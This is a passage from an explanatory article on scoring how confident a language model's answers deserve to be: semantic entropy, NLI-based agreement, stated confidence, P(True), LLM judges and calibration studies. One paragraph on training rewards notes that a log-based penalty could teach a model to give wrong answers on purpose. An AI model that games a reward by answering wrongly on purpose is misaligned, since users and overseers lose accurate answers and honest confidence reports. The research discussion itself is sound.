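EMR(y) = (number of samples identical to y) / m

Here two of the four samples match, so the rate is 0.50. If one of the matching samples had been worded "He was born in 1874", the rate would have dropped to 0.25 even though the meaning was the same. Exact match therefore works for multiple-choice letters and bare numbers but not for sentences.

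Non-contradiction probability (NCP) is more tolerant of wording. It uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a smaller language model trained to judge pairs of texts. For each pair, the NLI model gives three probabilities: that one text entails the other (if the first is true, the second must be), that they contradict each other, and that neither holds. The score is

NCP(y) = (1/m) × Σ (1 − pⱼ)

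where pⱼ is the probability of a contradiction between the original and sample j, averaged over the two orders in which the NLI model can read them. If the contradiction probabilities for the four samples are 0.01, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.98, the score is about 0.74. "September 1874" counts as support because it is compatible with "1874".

Embedding similarity is another option. A sentence encoder turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. Bouchard and Chauhan average it over the samples, add 1 and divide by 2, so an average similarity of 0.6 becomes a score of 0.8. This is quick to compute, but two sentences that differ only in a year may have very similar embeddings, even if the year is the only part that matters. BERTScore, which matches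 each token in one text to the most similar token in the other, has the same weakness.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The software groups two answers together if each entails the other in the context of the question. The context is necessary because "Paris" by itself doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

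If P(C) is the share of all m + 1 answers that fall into group C, semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

This is the discrete version, which needs only text. If logprobs are available, P(C) can instead come from the total probability of the answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions perform about equally well.

Entropy is highest when every answer has its own group, in which case it equals log(m + 1). Bouchard and Chauhan use this maximum to convert entropy into a confidence score, which they call normalized semantic negentropy (NSN):

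NSN = 1 − SE / log(m + 1)

The five answers about Holst form groups of three, one and one. "September 1874" entails "1874", but "1874" does not entail "September 1874", so the strict rule separates them. The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The maximum entropy for five answers is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats, so an entropy of 0.95 nats gives a normalized score of 1 − 0.95/1.61, or about 0.41.

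The table compares the three scores with what they would have been if "1872" had happened to be the original answer and the other four had been the samples.

| Scorer | Original is "1874" | Original is "1872" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match rate | 0.50 | 0 |
| Non-contradiction probability | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Normalized semantic negentropy | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Semantic entropy gives one score for all five answers, so it measures uncertainty about the question, U(x), and can't show that "1872" is a worse answer than "1874". None of the numbers in the table is the probability that an answer is right.

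### The first tests

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced agreement scoring for passages from models whose users can see only the output text. GPT-3 generated 238 passages about people at temperature 0, and annotators labelled their 1,908 sentences for accuracy. For each passage, the researchers drew 20 samples at temperature 1 and scored each sentence in the original by how well the samples supported it.

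One version of the method uses an NLI model, and another prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports the sentence. Both were scored by AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many flagged sentences are inaccurate as the threshold varies. The NLI version scored 92.50 out of 100 and the prompt version 93.42. Guessing would score about 73, because about 73% of the sentences contained at least a minor error, so the results are less close to perfect than they look. The prompt version also takes about 160 calls to a language model per passage, because a passage has eight sentences on average and each is compared with 20 samples. That seems like a lot of computation for an improvement of less than one point.

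Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of semantic entropy in *Nature*. They used 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic word problems. Six open-weight models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered each question in one sentence. GPT-4 graded one answer from each model, generated at temperature 0.1, against a reference answer. The researchers calculated the entropy from ten more answers generated at temperature 1.

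Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790. Entropy that treated every wording as a different answer scored 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning raised the score by about 0.10. A classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.687, and a method that showed the model its own sampled answers and asked whether the main one was true scored 0.698. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

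An AUROC of 0.79 still means that semantic entropy ranks about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers in the wrong order. Some of these failures involve errors that the models repeat consistently, which the method isn't meant to catch. Several of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers. Farquhar and colleagues withheld these passages because the models made too few errors with them, which also made the test more favourable to the method. A chatbot that searches for sources before answering may make a different mix of errors.

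### Softer groups and more varied answers

Later work has tried to fix two weaknesses of semantic entropy. The method treats two answers as either the same in meaning or different, with no degrees of similarity, and some models' answers vary too little when sampled.

In *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) let an answer belong partly to several groups, depending on how similar its embedding is to each group's centre. They also raise the uncertainty if the largest group is small or its members are not very alike. In their invented example, nine of ten answers name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. The partial memberships average 0.87 for Sydney and 0.13 for Canberra, which gives an uncertainty of 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. The adjustment raises it to 0.62, above the cut-off of 0.58, so the system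 declines to answer.

On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Karimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for token entropy. But token entropy doesn't account for meaning, so this comparison doesn't show how much the softer groups improve on ordinary semantic entropy.

Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, change the model instead of the scoring method. They found that LLaMA3-8B gave identical output in all ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. They therefore trained models on several wordings of each correct answer and trained them to prefer varied sets of answers to repetitive ones. Although the training examples vary only in wording, the trained models' answers became more varied in meaning, mainly on questions they got wrong.

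With both kinds of training, AUROC rose by 0.02 to 0.11 in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. However, ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of task also helped in most cases, and the gain over models trained that way was only 0.01 to 0.04. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which removes one of the main advantages of agreement scoring.

### Splitting long answers into claims

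Two good biographies of the same person can have few sentences in common, because one may cover family and the other career. A scorer that compares them as whole texts counts this difference in emphasis as a disagreement about facts. Most methods for long answers therefore split the original answer into claims and score each one.

Farquhar and colleagues scored individual claims in generated biographies by turning the claims back into questions. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. Of the 150 claims in the biographies, 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The claim's score was the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim, averaged over the six questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4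 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

GPT-4 often declined to answer these questions, and repeated refusals agree perfectly with one another. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assigned maximum uncertainty whenever more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Any agreement scorer needs a similar rule if the model is allowed to abstain.

A simpler method compares each claim directly with new versions of the whole answer. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared this with several alternatives. The score for a claim s is

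c(s) = (1/m) × Σ (probability that sample j entails s)

If the probabilities that five new biographies entail the claim "she trained as a lawyer" are 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.04 and 0.02, the claim's score is their average, about 0.58. A biography that doesn't mention her training lowers the score just as one that contradicts the claim does, so a true but minor detail can get a low score.

Bouchard and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 500 biographies and 400 short texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each of these original texts, they also sampled ten more answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the originals into claims and checked each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article. A claim counted as correct only if the article supported it, so some true claims probably counted as errors.

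The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for the best scorer of each type. The number of extra generations is for an answer with 25 claims. The graph method pools the distinct claims from all the answers, links each one to the answers that entail it, and scores each claim by how central it is in the resulting network.

| Method | Extra generations per answer | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography |
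|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim against the samples | 11 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Graph of claims and answers | 31 | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Questions made from claims | 176 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Each sentence against the samples | 10 | 0.65–0.72 | 0.56–0.67 |

Direct comparison of claims always scored within about 0.01 of the best method, and it needed about a third as many generations as the graph method. The question method needed the most computation and was the least accurate, partly because it is hard to write good questions about small claims. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." If the question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", the model may correctly answer "comedian" one time and "writer" the next, and the disagreement counts against a true claim. A question that mentions acting gives away the answer. Farquhar and colleagues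 used larger claims, which may explain their better results.

Scoring sentences worked less well than scoring claims because one sentence often contains several claims, some right and some wrong. Each biography had about five sentences but more than 20 claims.

### From claim scores to one score, or a shorter answer

Averaging the claim scores gives a score for the whole response. For biographies, the averaged direct-comparison scores had correlations of 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of correct claims, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Semantic entropy computed on whole biographies had correlations of 0.31 to 0.47. For the science and geography texts, the averaged scores had much weaker correlations, at 0.09 to 0.50, so good results on biographies are not a reliable guide to other subjects. Using the lowest claim score instead of the mean lowered the correlations by an average of 0.10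 to 0.17. Bouchard and colleagues note that the lowest score may still suit high-risk uses, where one unsupported claim is enough to require a review.

A system can also delete the low-scoring claims and have a language model rewrite the answer from the rest. Bouchard and colleagues call this technique, which comes from earlier work, uncertainty-aware decoding. When they removed the lower-scoring half of the claims in biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of correct claims rose from 0.72 to about 0.90.

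This improvement comes with a considerable loss of content. An average biography from that model had about 22 claims, of which roughly 16 were correct. After the cut, 11 claims remain and about 10 are correct, so the system has removed about five false claims and six true ones. That may be worthwhile for a medical summary but not for a list of research leads. The rewritten answer also reads more confidently than the original, and the reader can't see what is missing, so Bouchard and colleagues' software keeps the original answer and the scores of all its claims alongside the rewritten version.

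### Number of samples and cost

Early experiments drew many samples, but later results suggest that about five are enough for ranking. Bouchard and colleagues compared claims directly with samples and found that going from one sample to three raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. Bouchard and Chauhan say they drew as many as fifteen samples only to make their comparison of scorers robust, and that fewer are enough in practice.

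AUROC is an average over many answers, but the score of any one answer is still noisy with five samples. Suppose a model repeats the original answer 60% of the time and the threshold is 0.5. The exact match rate falls below the threshold in about 32% of runs with five samples and about 13% with twenty. A developer who wants the same answer to get the same decision each time may therefore need more samples than the AUROC results suggest.

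With five samples, the system generates six answers for every one it releases. Bouchard and Chauhan's software page lists the added cost of agreement scorers as high and the added delay as medium to high, or high to very high for long answers scored by claim. The samples don't depend on one another, so a system can shorten the delay by generating them at the same time, though the extra tokens still cost money. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the software produced nine samples together instead of making nine separate calls.

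Comparing the answers also takes time. Grouping ten answers that all mean the same thing requires comparing nine pairs, or 18 checks if the NLI model reads each pair in both orders. If all ten differ, there are 45 pairs and up to 90 checks, so the most uncertain questions are the slowest to score. For long texts, Bouchard and colleagues needed about 250 comparisons per answer at the claim level, which took about 2.5 hours per model and set of texts on one modest graphics processor. The sentence level needed about 50 comparisons per answer and took about half an hour. Neither time includes generation.

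If an answer has to appear quickly, Bouchard and Chauhan advise against scorers that use NLI models or BERTScore. Exact match and cosine similarity are faster, but the NLI-based scorers tended to perform best in their tests, so the faster scorers may miss more errors.

### Temperature and prompt

An agreement score depends on the temperature as well as on the model. In the earlier example of three tokens, the most probable one had a probability of 0.6 at temperature 1 but about 0.78 at temperature 0.5. If that token is the original answer, the expected exact match rate equals its probability, so at temperature 0 the rate is 1 even if the answer is wrong. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore needs a new check before it is used at another.

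Temperature's effect on ranking is less clear, since a change that lowers every score may leave the scores' order mostly intact. Farquhar and colleagues report that semantic entropy was not particularly sensitive to sampling details. Bouchard and colleagues used only one temperature and list this as a limitation. If post-training has concentrated a model's answers on one meaning, a higher temperature may change their wording more than their content.

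The prompt affects how much irrelevant variation the samples contain. Farquhar and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence" in their main experiment. For the biography questions, they asked GPT-4 to use as few words as possible, because it otherwise gave long, heavily hedged answers. Asking for a bare date or name makes the samples easier to compare, but if the system scores short answers and releases long ones, the score does not cover the extra details in them.

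### Errors made by the comparison model

Every scorer except exact match relies on another model to decide which texts agree, and that model can be wrong. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and its original answer, 1 October 1998, was correct. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year, so the software put them in separate groups and flagged the answer as a confabulation. Entropy computed over exact wordings did not flag it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the comparison model treats G12C and G12D as the same, the disagreement about sotorasib disappears and a wrong answer gets a high score.

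The score also depends on the rule for grouping answers. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers mean the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. In the Holst example, this rule would group "September 1874" with the three answers of "1874". That would leave groups of four and one, and the normalized score would rise from 0.41 to 0.69, although the model's answers are the same. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would release the answer under the looser rule but not under the stricter one.

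Splitting a long answer into claims appears to cause fewer problems. Two members of Bouchard's team checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misrepresented the original text and three that the software had missed. Another 13 made sense only in context, for example because they used a pronoun instead of a name. There is less evidence about NLI models, because the team used only one for all its comparisons. They say a different model could change both the scores and the ranking of methods.

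## Scores from asking a model to judge the answer

Agreement scores need several extra generations for every answer. Asking a language model how likely the answer is to be right usually takes less computation. The model that wrote the answer can give a figure in the same reply, using a few extra tokens, or a model can judge the finished answer in a second request.

There are four main procedures. In the simplest, called verbalized confidence, the model states its confidence in words or digits. In the second, known as P(True), the model labels its answer true or false, and the score is the probability it assigns to the token "True". In the third, the model grades its answer in a new conversation, and in the fourth, a different model grades it. The table shows each procedure applied to the answer "1874" for the year of Gustav Holst's birth, with invented replies.

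| Procedure | Request | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Give your best guess and the probability that it is correct | "1874", "0.95" | 0.95 |
| P(True) | Is the proposed answer (A) true or (B) false? | "(A)", with a token probability of 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Grading in a new conversation | A user has answered "1874". How likely is this to be correct, from 0% to 100%? | "70%" | 0.70 |
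| Grading by another model | Is this answer incorrect, uncertain or correct? | "uncertain" | 0.50 |

### Stated confidence

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of asking five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, how likely their answers were to be correct. The basic prompt begins "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct" and tells the model to write nothing else, so that software can extract the number. One variation asks for the answer first and the probability in the next message. Another asks for several guesses with a probability for each, and the system keeps the guess with the highest probability.

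The model can also choose from a list of phrases that runs from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted each phrase into a number in two ways. The first used a survey of 123 people about what such phrases mean to them. The second used how often the model was right when it chose that phrase on a separate set of graded questions.

The table gives GPT-4's calibration error on trivia, school science, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that target common misconceptions. For comparison, the first row uses agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that had the most common meaning.

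| Source of the score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement on all three sets. Asking for four guesses greatly improved calibration on the two sets where GPT-4 was badly calibrated. Tian and colleagues compare this to research in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives. But the calibration error on TruthfulQA remained high with either prompt, apparently because a model that has learned a misconception will both repeat it and state high confidence in it.

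ChatGPT's calibration error on the science questions rose from 0.234 to 0.340 when it gave its confidence in a second message instead of together with the answer.

### The probability of "True"

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic, introduced P(True). The researchers sampled an answer from a model, then showed the model the question and this "proposed answer" and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "(A)" as the next token. The verdict is a single token however the answer is phrased, so this method avoids the problem that a fact can be worded in many ways.

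Most of the models were base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5, whether the answer was right or wrong. Adding 20 worked examples mainly improved calibration and had less effect on how well P(True) ranked right answers above wrong ones. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

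Kadavath and colleagues also found that showing the model other answers it had given improved the scores considerably for short answers, but less for programs and worked mathematics solutions. In their example, the model judges whether James Monroe was the third president of the United States. The prompt first lists five "brainstormed ideas", among them Thomas Jefferson twice, and then asks about Monroe. The system has to generate these extra answers, so the method loses its advantage of needing less computation.

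P(True) needs token probabilities, which many interfaces don't return. Tian and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT for the verdict repeatedly and counted how often it replied "True". On trivia questions, this gave a calibration error of 0.164. Asking ChatGPT to state its confidence in a single reply reduced the error to 0.068 and required fewer replies.

### When the model grades its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues suspected that a model would have trouble judging its own answers, because it already rates an answer it has just produced as plausible. In their tests, answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to classify as right or wrong.

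In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how much a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have written it. They gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions and presented the same answer either as the model's previous reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages, and 27 for a scale of phrases from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 8, 11 and 22 points.

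Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend moving the answer into the user's message before asking for a score. This requires no training and works with any chat model. In their main experiment it lowered calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how they asked for the score.

The main experiment probably makes this remedy look better than it would be in practice. The researchers presented each of the four options to the model as an answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong and almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The models were overconfident, since their total confidence in the four options should have been 100% but averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as their own answers, and 135% to 243% when the options came from the user. In a second experiment, which had no answer options and so was closer to normal use,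 the remedy lowered calibration error by 0.06 to 0.18 on the same subjects.

### Judges and panels

An LLM judge is a language model that grades a finished answer. It can be the model that wrote the answer or a different one. Bouchard and Chauhan's software offers four reply formats, which CVS Health's *LLM-as-a-Judge* lists with their conversions:

| Format of the verdict | Conversion to a score |
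|---|---|
| Incorrect, uncertain or correct (the default) | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Incorrect or correct | 0 or 1 |
| A number from 0 to 1 | Used directly |
| A rating from 1 to 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 |

CVS Health's *Likert Scale Judge* defines 1 on the five-point scale as "completely incorrect", 3 as "partially correct" and 5 as "completely correct". For a long answer, a rating of 3 may mean that half the claims are wrong, which is not the same as a 50% chance that the whole answer is right.

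The format also limits the choice of threshold. With the default format, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 have the same effect, because both flag answers marked "uncertain" and pass those marked "correct". A developer who wants to flag only the most doubtful 5% of answers needs a finer scale.

A panel combines the scores of several judges, and CVS Health lists taking the lowest score and taking the highest as two ways to do this. If three judges give an answer 1, 0.75 and 0.5, it fails a threshold of 0.6 on the lowest score and passes on the highest. If the system uses the lowest, one low score is enough to withhold an answer. Each judge adds another request, and the system can't send any of them until the answer is complete.

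### How well calibrated recent models are

The broadest recent comparison of stated confidence, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including trivia, reading comprehension and logic problems from a law school entrance test. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic problems but underconfident on the science and reading questions, which were easy for them. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

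One question set, LifeEval, lets researchers compare a model's stated probability with a known one. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age they have already reached, and the model guesses their age at death. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. On average, the models stated 34% for the one-year range, when the true probability was about 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, when it was 92%.

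Reasoning models did far better on this test. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Both groups guessed ages about equally well, so the difference comes from the confidence figures rather than the answers. The reasoning models also gave more precise figures, with 61% of theirs being multiples of five, compared with 91% for the others.

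This test is unusually favourable, however. The prompt states the width of the range, which indicates how hard each question is, while a question about an obscure battle includes no such clue. The life tables may also have been in the training data, as Michael and colleagues note. The two groups of models also differ in size and developer, so the reasoning may not be the only cause.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, with GPT-5 tested at three levels of reasoning effort. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort, so raising effort above the standard setting brought no further improvement. Part of the gain over low effort may come from more accurate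 answers, because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

In the benchmark, 15 models each answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions three times. Lower scores are better, and guessing among the four options while always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than this, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Some questions had answers that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The better models mostly stated about 25% confidence on these, so they can report ignorance when they obviously can't know the answer.

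Results are less encouraging when the model has to find the answer in documents. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models 41 invented financial research tasks, three times each, and required a confidence score from 0 to 100 with every answer. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6-sol scored all 123 of its answers at 90 or above. The scores averaged 98.5, but 83% of the answers were right. With irrelevant documents mixed in, the answers it scored at 90 or above averaged 98.4, and 81% of them were right.

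Anthropic's Fable 5 did better with only the relevant documents. Of its 97 answers scored 90 or above, 95% were right, and their average score was also about 95. A threshold of 90 would have held back 8 of Fable 5's 13 wrong answers, along with 18 right ones. The same threshold would have let through all 21 of GPT-5.6-sol's wrong answers.

These gaps may be overstated, because the grading program marked some correct answers wrong for their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". With irrelevant documents present, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80, but the share fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. Sánchez concludes that confident errors remain common under either grading, though their exact share is uncertain.

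### When and how to ask

A system could avoid generating an answer by asking the model for its confidence first. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence as a percentage before they attempted each question, and again in a separate request that showed them their finished answer and told them they had written it. The questions came from TriviaQA, an online mathematics forum and a collection of logic puzzles.

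| Model and questions | AUROC, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.20 → 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.38 → 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 → 0.69 | 0.48 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.07 → 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.19 → 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.34 → 0.47 |

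Seeing the answer usually helped, most of all for Claude on mathematics, where its scores before seeing the answer had been no better than guessing. On logic puzzles, Claude's calibration became clearly worse after it saw its own solution, possibly because a long chain of reasoning looks persuasive even if it contains a mistake. Kale also found that translating questions into Marathi, an Indian language, left calibration largely unchanged. Calibration was much worse on questions about local events in the region where Marathi is spoken, so missing knowledge seems to have mattered more than the language.

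The trivia results conflict with those in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), which reports AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for confidence that two models stated along with their answers, also on TriviaQA. Some of the difference may come from the models and the prompts. Meyer and colleagues also corrected benchmark errors that would have counted some right answers as wrong. But they used only 100 questions, and the models got nine and eight of them wrong. AUROC compares each wrong answer with every right one, so with only nine wrong answers, one more given with high confidence could have lowered it by about 0.1. Kale's 750 questions give a steadier estimate, though benchmark errors may have lowered it.

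Meyer and colleagues also asked for confidence in the same answers using reworded but equivalent prompts. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of decisions changed at a threshold of 0.8. A developer who rewrites the prompt should therefore check the threshold again.

### Rewarding honest figures

Prompting relies on whatever ability a model already has to report its confidence. Training can reward that ability directly, but the usual reward for right answers doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

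Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty that depends on the stated confidence. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program grades the answer as a = 1 if it is right and a = 0 if it is wrong, and the reward is

R = a − (q − a)²

A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. Suppose the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

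p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and reduces the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true probability. If p is 0.6, stating 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while stating 1 earns 0.20. When the model states p, its average reward is p², which is largest for the answer most likely to be right. The model therefore gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose chances are easier to predict.

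A proper scoring rule is a penalty that is lowest for honest probabilities, but not every such rule works here. If the penalty were the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual outcome, an answer with an honest confidence of 0.5 would score 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0, so training could teach the model to give wrong answers on purpose. The squared penalty avoids this because it is never more than 1.

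Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that doubt was often justified. The table compares the model trained with their reward to one trained with the usual reward, and includes two other ways of scoring the second model's answers. The last two columns are averages over six question sets not used in training.

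| Method | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Usual reward, token probabilities | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Usual reward, separate trained classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with the squared penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

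The penalty made the confidence figures on HotpotQA almost perfectly calibrated, with little loss of accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). It had a smaller effect on ranking, where token probabilities did slightly better on that set. On unfamiliar questions the new reward was the best of the four methods, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points. The mathematics shows which figures receive the highest reward during training, but it can't guarantee that the model will give the right figure for a new kind of question.

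### What trained confidence measures

Kadavath and colleagues had already found this limit. They trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer, a score called P(IK), for "I know". After training on trivia alone, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a task of supplying the last word of a story. When the training also included that task and others, its AUROC on the story task rose to 0.85.

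In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) used adapters and a linear probe to train ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's score had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics held out of the training set. The two figures use different measures of confidence, so training may not account for the whole improvement.

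Yax and colleagues then compared the trained score with output consistency, which measures how strongly the model favours one option, whether or not that option is correct. Output consistency is calculated like normalized semantic negentropy, but from the probabilities of the answer options instead of the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives one wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Its consistency is about 0.88, but its accuracy is 0.01.

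On questions close to the training data, the trained score followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's score had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions about new specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, so the score was high for many questions on which the model reliably chose a wrong option. The scores of models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely when the researchers tested them on science or medicine.

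Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can detect how concentrated its own answers are on any subject, but has to learn from graded examples how often it is right on a given subject. If so, calibration training on general questions produces a score that resembles agreement among repeated answers and also misses errors the model makes consistently. Catching those errors would require graded examples from the subject on which people will use the system. The study tested only fairly small models that answered immediately, so it does not show whether a model that reasons first, like the one Damani and colleagues trained, would do better.

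### Confidence score or output check

Bouchard and Chauhan classify LLM judges as uncertainty scorers, alongside scorers based on token probabilities and agreement. Databricks' *Scorers and LLM judges*, the documentation for a commercial evaluation tool, describes them as a way to grade an application's output against set criteria, during development and in live use. The result can be a number, a category, or pass or fail. The two descriptions are compatible because the term "LLM judge" means that a language model does the grading, without specifying what evidence it uses.

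Suppose a chatbot states that the maximum daily dose of a medicine is 40 mg. If the same model then receives only the question and the answer and replies that the answer is 80% likely to be right, that percentage is a confidence score because it depends on what the model learned in training. If the prompt also includes the manufacturer's leaflet and asks whether it supports the 40 mg figure, the judge is doing output-level checking because it compares the text with a source. This is true even if the judge is the same model and replies with a number between 0 and 1. Checking whether the answer tells the reader to consult a pharmacist is also output-level checking, because the judge is applying a rule.

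A grade from a different model that consults no source is harder to classify. The second model may have learned facts that the first did not, and in that sense its grade adds outside evidence. But the grade is still a model's estimate from memory, and nobody can trace it to a document, so it seems more sensible to treat it as a confidence score.

A second model is also not fully independent of the first. The six models in Sánchez's tests came from six companies, yet they tended to fail the same tasks. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under the provisional regrading, where 0 means no relationship. Those figures are for answering questions, not judging answers, but a judge that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to catch it.

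## Turning a raw signal into a number between 0 and 1

A user who sees 0.81 next to an answer can't tell how the software produced it. The software may have only rescaled one signal to fit the range from 0 to 1 (normalization), averaged the results of several scorers, or used graded answers to convert a score into an estimated probability that the answer is right (calibration). Reading 0.81 as an 81% chance that the answer is right is reasonable only after calibration, and only for answers similar to the graded ones.

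### Normalization

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers have the same meaning, but it has no fixed upper limit, because it can grow with the number of answers. For a given number of answers n, there is a limit. Suppose the answers form k groups. The entropy is the average of log(1/P) over the groups, weighted by their shares P. The logarithm curves downwards, so an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average:

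SE = Σ P log(1/P) ≤ log(Σ P × 1/P) = log k

There can't be more groups than answers, so the entropy is at most log n, and normalized semantic negentropy stays between 0 and 1:

NSN = 1 − SE / log n

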